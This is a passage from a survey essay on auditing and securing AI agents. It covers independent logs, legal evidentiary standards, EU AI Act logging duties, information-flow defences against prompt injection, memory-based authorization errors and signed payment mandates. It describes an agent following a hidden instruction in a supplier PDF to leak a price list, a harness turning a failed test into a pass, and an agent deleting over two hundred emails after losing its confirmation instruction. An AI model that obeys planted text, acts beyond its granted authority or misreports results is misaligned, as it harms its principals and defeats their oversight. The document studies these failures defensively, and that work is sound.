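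Many agents lack even a hash chain. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

### Four emails in March

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an example to show what a log can and can't establish. They invented the records for teaching and ran no agent. In the example, a firm's agent summarises the documents in one folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

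Nobody can check this statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, a rule for what counts as approval or the records that would settle it. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. They rewrite the firm's statement to say that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so nobody has to approve each email separately.

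Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own log. The firm's authorization server logs each grant it issues. Every external email has to pass through the mail gateway, which logs each delivery and computes the attachment's hash itself.

The claim that every email in March complied with P-7 is contradicted if the records show that even one broke it. The claim is supported only if the records show that the auditor has every email from that month and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

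| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash | Complied |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to an outside address, with a matching hash | Broke P-7 |
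| tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier to link it to other records | Lost for that hour | A delivery, but nothing about approval | Undecidable |
| The fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The records for tx-19 match. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery a second after that. These records would support a claim about this email alone. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to find a similar match for every delivery in the gateway's log.

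For tx-23, the email to press@example.net, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's account but no grant. The server's log is complete and contains no grant either, so nobody had issued one. This single violation contradicts the claim that the agent kept to the rules all month, however many other emails complied.

Someone may well have clicked "yes", so the firm might call this a technicality. Zhao and colleagues accept that the user may have intended to send the email. Their verdict contradicts the rewritten claim about P-7, but the firm's original statement could still be true in an ordinary sense. However, the evidence for the click comes from the agent's own interface, and a fault could make that interface log a confirmation that nobody gave. A draft IETF standard on agent authorization (2026) also says that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as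 sufficient.

The agent's log contains no grant for tx-31 either, but this time the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a user may have approved a grant that no surviving record contains. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure. This gives operators an incentive to lose logs, since a lost log can turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

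The gateway recorded four deliveries, but the agent's log has only three entries, so the gateway's record is the only evidence of the last email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. The agent may have sent the email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor could tell these cases apart if the gateway had recorded which program connected to it.

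### Why support needs a second record

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log is never enough to show that the agent kept to the rules. An agent might send only emails *a* and *b* in March, each with a valid grant. Or it might also send *c* without a grant and leave it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

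An auditor therefore needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. The obvious source is a record the agent doesn't write, which in the example is the gateway's log. The auditor can compare it with the agent's log to find deliveries the agent never logged and logged emails that never went out.

The permission must also be tied to the details of the action. Suppose the server had recorded only that the user approved "sending an email". The user might have approved sending this attachment to a newspaper, or might have approved a letter to the firm's lawyers, after which the agent sent something else to the newspaper. The records would be the same in both cases, so the auditor couldn't call the claim supported. The IETF draft requires audit records to include the tool and the action requested, but its minimum list doesn't mention the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum without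 showing whether the user approved the email that was sent.

Finally, the auditor has to test completeness separately from integrity. Even if the agent's log had signatures, a hash chain and outside checkpoints, the auditor could not use it to tell the two versions of March apart, because *c* never entered the log. This condition follows from the need for an independent record and doesn't add another record to collect, but it is worth stating separately because operators often present a signed log as if it were a full audit trail.

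An agent's log can thus more easily contradict than support the operator's claim that the agent kept to the rules. One logged email with no match in a complete list of grants is enough to contradict the claim, but no number of compliant entries can support it.

These results hold only if the writers of the independent records are accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That may satisfy a manager checking on the agent's team. A client suing the firm has less reason to accept this arrangement and would want at least one record from another company.

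The independent record also has to cover every path an agent's actions can take. Supporters of provenance can reply that software should make recording unavoidable. *Right to History* (2026) describes a small trusted software core that is meant to keep a complete record of every agent action on the user's own machine. The record is complete only if no action can bypass the recording point, which developers have to test. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with such a control point, withdrew an earlier claim to cover 100% of paths after 43 of 59 were found to go through it in a new count.

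### How well an outside record works

Dai and colleagues built an independent ledger for coding agents, using a separate process to log everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. They then used simple rules to compare this ledger with the harness's own record. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check.

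In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the rules before they collected the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but, with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. These false alarms fell to one after the researchers added more exceptions, some of them written after reading the records.

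Careful reading is an unreliable way to tell whether a record has been altered. A majority vote among three human readers detected 37% of the altered records. One AI examiner detected about half and rarely flagged a genuine record as altered. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the genuine records.

Where a log is recorded also matters. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The log of messages to the model then contained the same false pass as the harness's record. The log of programs revealed the failure in all 11 runs in which the test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code.

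The researchers also considered that the operator might rewrite the ledger. For one set of runs, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copies come from another company, as the firm's client would want. But they cover only the conversation with the model, so they would not show whether an email had gone out or who had approved it.

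The results are good evidence that a second record can reveal omissions and inventions. They are weaker evidence about agents that work for days across several companies, because these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, proposes that every participant in a transaction write its own record, with independent third-party logging as an option. That would give an auditor several accounts to compare.

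Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In tests reported in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Privacy is a more serious problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. Zhao and colleagues would limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule requires, which is another reason to decide which claim needs proof before collecting the evidence.

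### From log entries to legal findings

A log can be complete and still lack the facts a court needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test of evidentiary adequacy to determine when a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events. The record must classify the events in the terms the law uses. It must also contain the relation the answer depends on, such as who authorised an action or where a piece of data came from.

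One of Janssen's questions is whether protected data left a controlled environment. A bare log of tx-23 might show that the agent sent an email at a certain time and had permission to use the mail system. It wouldn't show whether the attachment contained protected data, or whether the recipient's system counted as outside the controlled environment. The attachment's hash would identify the file, but someone would still have to find the file and classify its contents.

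An auditor also needs to know whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. Suppose the user had cancelled the grant for tx-19 two seconds after approving it, one second before the agent sent the email. A log of actions would still show an email with a grant number beside it. To find out that the permission had ended, the auditor would need a record of when the grant began, what it covered and when the user cancelled it.

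Nian and colleagues prove a similar point about rules that a program can check. If a log's format leaves out a field that the rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

One could object that the test is close to a truism, since a record can't establish a fact it lacks. Janssen concedes that it would be trivial if the logs in use already carried the necessary labels and relations. The test is still useful in practice because it shows that a company gains little by logging more events in the same inadequate format. Meeting the test isn't enough, because a well-labelled record can still be false or incomplete. An auditor would need both Janssen's labels and Zhao and colleagues' second writer.

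### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs, but it doesn't require a second writer. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, it describes the purposes of the logs but doesn't specify which fields they must contain.

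This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets two dates for it:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their connection with products under the EU laws listed in Annex I

In general, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

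The firm's document agent might not count as high-risk. Even if it did, Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log, so the firm could apparently comply by keeping a log that only its agent writes. Janssen finds a stronger argument for better records in Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. A firm can't use its records to prove that oversight was possible if they don't show whether a person was able to intervene. Janssen doesn't claim that either article requires a particular format.

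### What perfect records would leave open

According to Zhao and colleagues, the log would have limits even if the firm had lost no records and every delivery in March had matched a grant. The records wouldn't show what the user understood or intended when approving an email, or who was legally responsible for it. An action might have taken a path that nobody recorded. Whether the agent kept to a rule such as "discloses no identifying information" also depends on what a document means, which can't be determined from a log's fields. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper that relies on their result, requires some records to state explicitly what they do not establish.

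For narrower claims, the remaining dispute is largely practical, and experiments could help resolve it. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, but they describe a test. Researchers would plant known violations in a set of complete records, then delete fields, entries or the independent log, and re-sign the shortened agent log. They would count how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often auditors correctly answered "undecidable", and how often auditors reported a violation that the records didn't establish.

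Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases, the first with a plain log, the second with the relations between events added, and the third with legal labels added as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, Janssen's test would be wrong or trivial. No results are available yet. If auditors in Zhao and colleagues' experiment often accepted the shortened logs because the signatures verified, that would be strong evidence that signed logs create false confidence. If they usually asked for the gateway's record instead, defenders of provenance could reasonably reply that competent auditors already know how much a signature proves.

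## Does a valid credential still mean anything when the agent has been hijacked?

An agent's records can be complete and its signatures valid even when it was following a stranger's instructions. Suppose a supplier's PDF contained a hidden instruction to forward the price list, and the sales manager's agent obeyed. The agent would have sent the email with its own key, under a permission she had really given it, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with the key or the permission. A credential can therefore be valid when the action is the opposite of what the principal wanted. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness.

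The objection doesn't require an attacker to break the cryptography, because the agent that reads the attacker's planted text already holds the key.

### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | Why it still passes after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of the agent's private key signed exactly this request | The agent signs the stranger's request with its own key |
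| Access token | The principal granted this kind of action, and the grant is still in force | The manager did allow the agent to send mail |
| Model hash | The weights match the ones on record | Planted text changes what the model reads and leaves the weights alone |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program is running, unmodified, in a protected environment | It is the right program, reading a document as it normally would |
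| Zero-knowledge proof | The agent had permission, without revealing more than that | The permission is real |

A model hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the agent is running it. Hardware attestation can show this by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that keeps its contents from the operating system and even from the machine's owner. The chip can prove to a distant bank that a particular program is running inside. That proof would expose an operator who had swapped the approved agent for another, but not a hostile document, because the approved program is supposed to read documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model takes in its context as one stream of text that may combine several sources. An order in a PDF therefore reaches the model in much the same way as an order from the manager.

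Otsuka and colleagues look at two newer techniques that come somewhat closer to addressing the problem. In one, the agent's identity includes a "behavioural contract", a set of hard limits that software enforces while the agent runs. This could stop a hijacked agent from exceeding those limits, but not from following a stranger's orders within them. The other, SVIP, converts a model's internal states into a signal that outsiders can check to confirm that a specific model produced a specific output. A hijacked model would pass this check because it is still the same model.

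An attacker exploiting EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, would have needed no password or forged token, because the assistant already had access to the user's data. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that agents keep between tasks. The phishing emails that Mascellino described are weaker evidence, since finding them doesn't show that any assistant obeyed them.

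A valid credential is still useful when an agent has been hijacked. In the earlier hotel example, the hijacked booking agent couldn't exceed its limit, and the company would know which agent to suspend. Otsuka and colleagues describe valid credentials as necessary but not sufficient. Their objection refutes the view that a signature proves good conduct, but it doesn't rule out a better kind of provenance that records where the instruction came from as well as who carried it out.

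### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described the same problem long before language models. Tymshare sold time on shared computers and let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory.

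All the permissions were genuine. The customer was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in its directory. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It needed its own authority to write the statistics, but should have used only the customer's to write the debugging output.

Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good solution, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to write to it. Tymshare first added a command that let a program state whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred "capabilities", which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and presumably had none for the billing records.

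The sales manager's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has her permission to send mail, and any document it opens can suggest what to send and to whom. Capabilities alone help less here, because a programmer could write the compiler to always use the customer's capability for the customer's output, but a language model chooses anew each time, and planted text can influence that choice. So something outside the model has to track which words came from whom.

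### Labelling data by its source

Information-flow control is an established way of doing this. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before allowing an action. Wang and colleagues list several recent agent defences that work this way, including CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL divides the work between two models, a pattern the programmer Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the central idea is to put untrusted results into variables, so that the planning model can refer to them without reading them.

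Suppose the manager asks her agent to summarise the supplier's PDF and email the summary to her colleague Priya. A system like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the PDF, gets a summary and sends the summary to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the text of the PDF in a variable and labels it untrusted.
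3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the PDF and writes the summary. The summary inherits the untrusted label.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels against a policy. Priya's name came from the manager, so the recipient is trusted. The summary is untrusted, but the policy can allow that for the body of a message.

The hidden order reaches only the second model, which can't send anything. The order could still ruin the summary, for instance by making the model leave out a price increase, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

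Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for combining labels in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If the agent derives something from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, then:

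*the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted*

*readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear on both lists. Suppose the auditors, the manager and Priya may read the price list, while the supplier, the manager and Priya may read the PDF. An email that draws on both documents may go only to the manager and Priya.

FIDES can then enforce two policies. Under the first, an agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the choice of that action. Under the second, it may send data only to people on the list of readers. The second policy would limit what a hijacked agent could leak, though it wouldn't prevent the hijacking.

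Some requests don't fit a plan written in advance. If the manager asks the agent to check her inbox and add any proposed meeting to her calendar, the next step depends on what the emails say. FIDES lets the planning model send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a meeting request. An attacker might cause the isolated model to return the wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into a single "yes" or "no", so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on the answer.

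### Protection and its cost

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents office tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four recent models on the 21 AgentDojo tasks set in the chat service Slack. With no attack, CaMeL completed only 4 to 6 of the tasks with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off, depending on the model. The two-model design stayed in place in both cases, so the policy checks account for the difference.

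Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, which completed 8 to 10 tasks with policies on. ELBA checks each piece of code an agent writes before running it, and lets the agent alternate between reading data and planning its next step. ELBA scored better than CaMeL in their comparison, but turning on its policies also made it fail many tasks, so the problem isn't unique to CaMeL.

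No attack succeeded against CaMeL in any of the 105 combinations of task and attack, but none succeeded with the policies off either, so the benchmark's standard attacks are a weak test of how much the policies help current models. Zhou and colleagues therefore made a harder test for ELBA. Whenever one of its sub-agents received planted text, they replaced the sub-agent's entire task with the attacker's instructions. Without policies, 15% to 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 2,940 runs with policies on. AgentDojo scored 29 of those runs as successful attacks, but the researchers checked each one and found no security violation.

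This is strong evidence for tracking sources, because the protection held even though the experimenters had forced the models to obey. But the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their ordinary tasks with policies on, compared with 67% to 76% without them.

The results for FIDES are older and come from GPT-4o, which was much easier to hijack. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. However, they had labelled as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack used. The result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not that a company would label its own data correctly. On the Slack tasks, the completion rate fell from 93.3% for the unprotected basic agent to 47.6% for FIDES. The basic agent completed only 20% under the same kind of policies, so hiding untrusted data from the model, as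 FIDES does, still helped considerably.

Many of the failures on banking tasks were by design. The user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a payment, and a system that bars untrusted data from choosing actions has to refuse. Such requests are common, since a bill specifies how much to pay and to which account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the standard remedy, endorsement, in which someone allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a particular purpose. Someone still has to decide which documents to endorse, and if the manager endorses every bill without looking, an attacker can exploit this by sending her a false one.

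Labels also tend to spread, because everything an agent does after reading something untrusted may inherit the label, even if the text had no influence. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent inspect untrusted material in a confined side process and then carry on with its main work. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no observed attacks in 1,320 protected runs. *Sightline* (2026) describes an attempt to identify which inputs contributed to an action, so that software can drop the other labels. A policy that used the remaining labels blocked all 34 attempted attack actions. These tests differ too much from Zhou and colleagues' for a direct comparison with CaMeL, but they suggest that better labelling can reduce how much such protections limit an agent's work.

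### Where the text came from and what it may authorise

The software can label the source of a piece of text only if it has that information. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) studied agents that read Android phones through the accessibility interface, which was designed for tools such as screen readers. In the cases they inspected, the interface identified the app displaying the text but not the web page the text came from. An advertisement embedded in a trusted app would therefore look to the agent like part of the app.

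Ahn and Lee also built a monitor that held back actions after an agent had read from an untrusted app. It blocked every attack they had selected for the tested runs, but it also blocked harmless messages. In one test, it carried its record of an untrusted source into a later, unrelated task.

They separate the source of data from permission to use it. An action *a* should go ahead only if both conditions hold:

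*Allow(a) = SourceEligible(a) ∧ TaskAuthorized(a)*

The symbol ∧ means "and". The agent may be sending text from an approved website to a recipient the user never approved. Or it may be sending the right recipient an attachment from the wrong document.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard based on the second condition. Its principle is that untrusted material may inform an agent's reasoning but can't authorise an action. For example, if a manual gives an outside web address for audit reports, the agent can learn that the address exists, but the manual doesn't give it permission to send the company's reports there.

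Before each action, AIRGuard identifies the type of action, its target, its likely effect and the material that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers the action. Attenuation also applies between the user's task and each step the agent takes. Depending on the risk, AIRGuard may allow the action, ask the user, run it in isolation or block it. It also keeps a history of actions, because reading a password file and contacting an outside server may each look routine but are suspicious together.

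Qin and colleagues tested the guard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap uses malicious add-ons and helper files, and DTAP-150 covers work in areas such as finance, law and telecommunications.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AIRGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
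| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |

AIRGuard loses far fewer ordinary tasks than CaMeL did in Zhou and colleagues' test, though the benchmarks were different. But it doesn't offer the same guarantee, because it has to judge whether an action is risky and sometimes gets this wrong. Of the 17 attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models on AgentTrap, 11 succeeded because the guard failed to recognise the decisive step as part of an attack.

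Enforcing the policy outside the model also made a large difference. When Qin and colleagues only added AIRGuard's policy to GPT-5.4-mini's instructions, the attack rate on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%. The full guard reduced it to 4%.

### When an agent's own notes become permissions

An agent can end up with false instructions even without an attacker. Agents that work for weeks can't reread everything, so they keep a condensed memory, which may include what their principal has allowed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) mentions an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its context, then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

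Cerruti and colleagues studied such failures by having one model turn an invented company's history into a memory and a second model act on that memory alone. A hidden ledger recorded what the company had actually authorised. In one case, an approver let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later restricted the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That record gave nobody any authority, but the first model added refreshments to the stored permission, and the second model would then order them.

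The second model acted on what was in its memory. It took the unauthorised action in 99% of trials when its memory contained a false permission, and in 1 of 390 trials when the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else.

The researchers also tested what happens when the agent's own log becomes part of the history. For three rounds, they added a line after each request about what the agent had decided, then had the first model update the memory. A control group received the same number of updates, with neutral notices in place of the log lines. The first model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log lines, compared with 4 in the control. It had mostly treated an order, a refusal or a request for someone else's approval as permission.

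These records raised the rate of unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points, but by the third round the agents carried out authorised requests at a rate 14.3 points lower than in the control. This drop was largest in the cybersecurity cases, where the memories also retained fewer genuine permissions, an average of 4.4 compared with 5.8. Cerruti and colleagues couldn't identify which log lines had displaced the genuine permissions. Their cases were synthetic, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain.

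This finding complicates the advice to log everything an agent does. A log is useful to an auditor, but if the agent also learns from it, each line needs to be labelled as granting no authority. Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited was someone entitled to grant it. This filter would exclude the 171 records. In their main tests, it cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorised ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Some false permissions survived because they named the right approver but had the wrong scope or expiry date.

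Rebuilding the memory from the full history at regular intervals worked better, reducing unauthorised actions from an average of 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate work overall. However, the model had to read up to three times as much text, and the improvement depended on timing because later updates could introduce new errors.

### What source labels would reveal about the price list

If the sales manager's company had tracked sources, its software would have stopped the email that the planted instruction called for, because the outside address came from the supplier's PDF. Even if the policy had been too loose to stop the email, the source labels would have led investigators to the PDF, and the manager would have been much less likely to take the blame.

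If the manager had typed the address herself, it would have been labeled trusted. The integrity policy would then have allowed the email, whether she was serving a customer or taking the list to her next employer. The confidentiality policy could still have blocked the email if the company had specified who may read the price list. Costa and colleagues argue that where only the integrity policy applies, one can assume a disclosure was intentional because trusted data led to it. That assumption seems fair if she typed the address, but not if the agent chose it.

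An agent might choose the wrong address because of a goal it picked up in training, or because it confused two firms in the company's own address book. Neither case involves untrusted data, so the integrity policy would allow both emails. The list of readers might block them because of the recipient, but the labels wouldn't show whether the agent had been disloyal or careless. If the manager had only written "send it to the auditors", the labels also wouldn't show whether she had meant that firm.

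## Can a signature record what the user wanted?

Source labels can show that an instruction came from the user, but not what the user meant by it. Payment companies are trying to record some of that meaning by having users sign a description of what they want before an agent shops for them. If this worked fully, the provenance record would include the user's intent, and a shop could check a purchase against it as easily as it checks a signature.

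The most direct attempt to record a user's intent in a signature is *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026. Fourez (2026) introduces it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* by asking how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked" and nothing more. The specification deals fairly well with the "nothing more" part, but showing that the agent did exactly what the user asked is harder.

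### From card provider to buyer to agent

Suppose Leila asks her shopping agent to buy her eight-year-old daughter a junior tennis racket and some balls from a particular shop for less than $300. (The example adapts one of Mastercard's.) She won't be there when the agent pays, so the purchase needs three layers of signed data.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
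| 1 | The company that provides Leila's card credential | Her email address, the last four digits of her card and the public key of her phone | About a year |
| 2 | Leila's phone | Her limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment details for the card network, and the final basket for the shop | About five minutes |

Layers 1 and 2 each contain the public key that the next signature has to match, so anyone who receives the chain can follow it from the agent to Leila's phone and then to the card provider. The two parts of the third layer share a hash of the checkout, which ties the payment to this basket only. If Leila were present to approve the exact basket and price, two layers would be enough. Her approval would last about 15 minutes, and the agent would only pass it on.

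Selective disclosure lets the agent show the shop and the card network only the details they need from what Leila signed. The signed document contains hashes in place of the details. To reveal one detail, the agent sends it with the random string that went into its hash, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks it against the one in the document. The random string stops a recipient from working out hidden details by hashing likely values. If Leila had approved three shops, the one making the sale would need to see only its own name on the list.

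Software can enforce some of what Leila signed. An IETF draft lists the available limits as merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and how often a payment may recur. Her signature also covers other fields, including the product's name, brand, colour and size, but the draft treats these as context rather than as limits for software to enforce.

### Google's payments protocol

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, a broader system for agent payments that Google announced in September 2025. Verifiable Intent is designed to work with AP2. AP2 calls its signed authorisations "mandates". An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorises a specific purchase. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the price,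 but "close to the main stage" depends on the venue and on what the user considers close.

When the user will be absent, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. She approves this on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. Ordinary software also checks the final basket. For example, if the mandate allows red shoes or blue shoes plus a pair of socks, the shop must reject a basket with both pairs of shoes. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs can ask her to return and confirm.

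The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so a misunderstanding can get into the record before anyone signs it. The signature may not be the user's own either, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with the company's key. A shop then has to trust that company's word that the user approved.

Neither proposal is a finished industry standard. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported that Google and Mastercard handed them to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, in April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Alliance's group that is writing the payment specifications. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two proposals as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop further.

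That work was still going on in September, according to McConvey's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026). The same month, FIDO's chief executive was still calling for open standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has also released a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the companies handling a card payment see what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely share with each other today.

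### The wrong racket

Now suppose Leila's agent lists five acceptable rackets, one of which is a full-size adult model. She sees five product names on her phone, doesn't recognise any, and approves the list. Two days later the agent buys the adult racket.

| What Leila signed | What the agent bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From this shop | From this shop | Passes |
| No more than $300 in total | $241 | Passes |
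| One racket from the list, and one can of balls | A listed racket and one can of balls | Passes |
| Within seven days | After two days | Passes |
| Description: junior size | Adult size | No software checks this |

Every signature is valid and the agent has stayed within every enforceable limit, but the racket is too long for an eight-year-old. The card network is unlikely to notice, because selective disclosure can hide the basket from it. A person at the shop who looked at the order might notice.

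The record helps the shop more than it helps Leila. If she disputes the charge, the shop can show that she approved this racket as one of five. She can point to the words "junior size", which she also signed, so the record at least preserves evidence that the agent got it wrong. Neither Verifiable Intent nor AP2 sets rules for deciding such a dispute. She would probably send the racket back under the shop's ordinary returns policy.

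A stricter mandate would have prevented this mistake. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit if they specify how software should evaluate them, and a maximum racket length would be easy to check. But the agent might then buy a short racket that is too heavy, or one in a colour Leila's daughter hates. Leila could keep adding limits, but eventually it would be quicker to choose the racket herself. She may also not realise some of what she wants until she sees what arrives.

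### What the word "verified" promises

Bhatia and Neuman consider the cryptography in Verifiable Intent sound and object mainly to the name. A system can confirm after the purchase that Leila's agent spent less than $300. In their view, it can never confirm that the purchase matched her wish, because nobody can observe the wish. "Verified" suggests that someone has confirmed the match. They worry that auditors, regulators and users will conclude that cryptography has solved this problem, which it doesn't address.

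Mastercard's specification carefully separates enforceable limits from descriptive fields, so an engineer who reads it is unlikely to make that mistake. AP2's documentation is less precise. It says that the limits in a mandate, which Leila's purchase would meet, let a recipient verify that the purchase will "match the User's intent". This is the confusion Bhatia and Neuman describe.

Bhatia and Neuman discuss a 2025 review by Shi and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion using Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. Under this theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Shi and colleagues infer that checking an agent's behaviour against such a property across all inputs is undecidable.

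Bhatia and Neuman's argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, which applies to properties with an exact definition. They say that a user's intent has none. The theorem also matters less at a checkout than it might seem, because the shop only has to check one basket, not predict everything the agent could ever do. If Leila's wish had an exact definition that a program could evaluate, the shop's software could compare the basket with it.

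Intent has formal definitions, such as the one by Ward and colleagues. But applying that definition directly requires knowing what someone values and believes, and this information is missing in Leila's case.

### Three problems with thresholds

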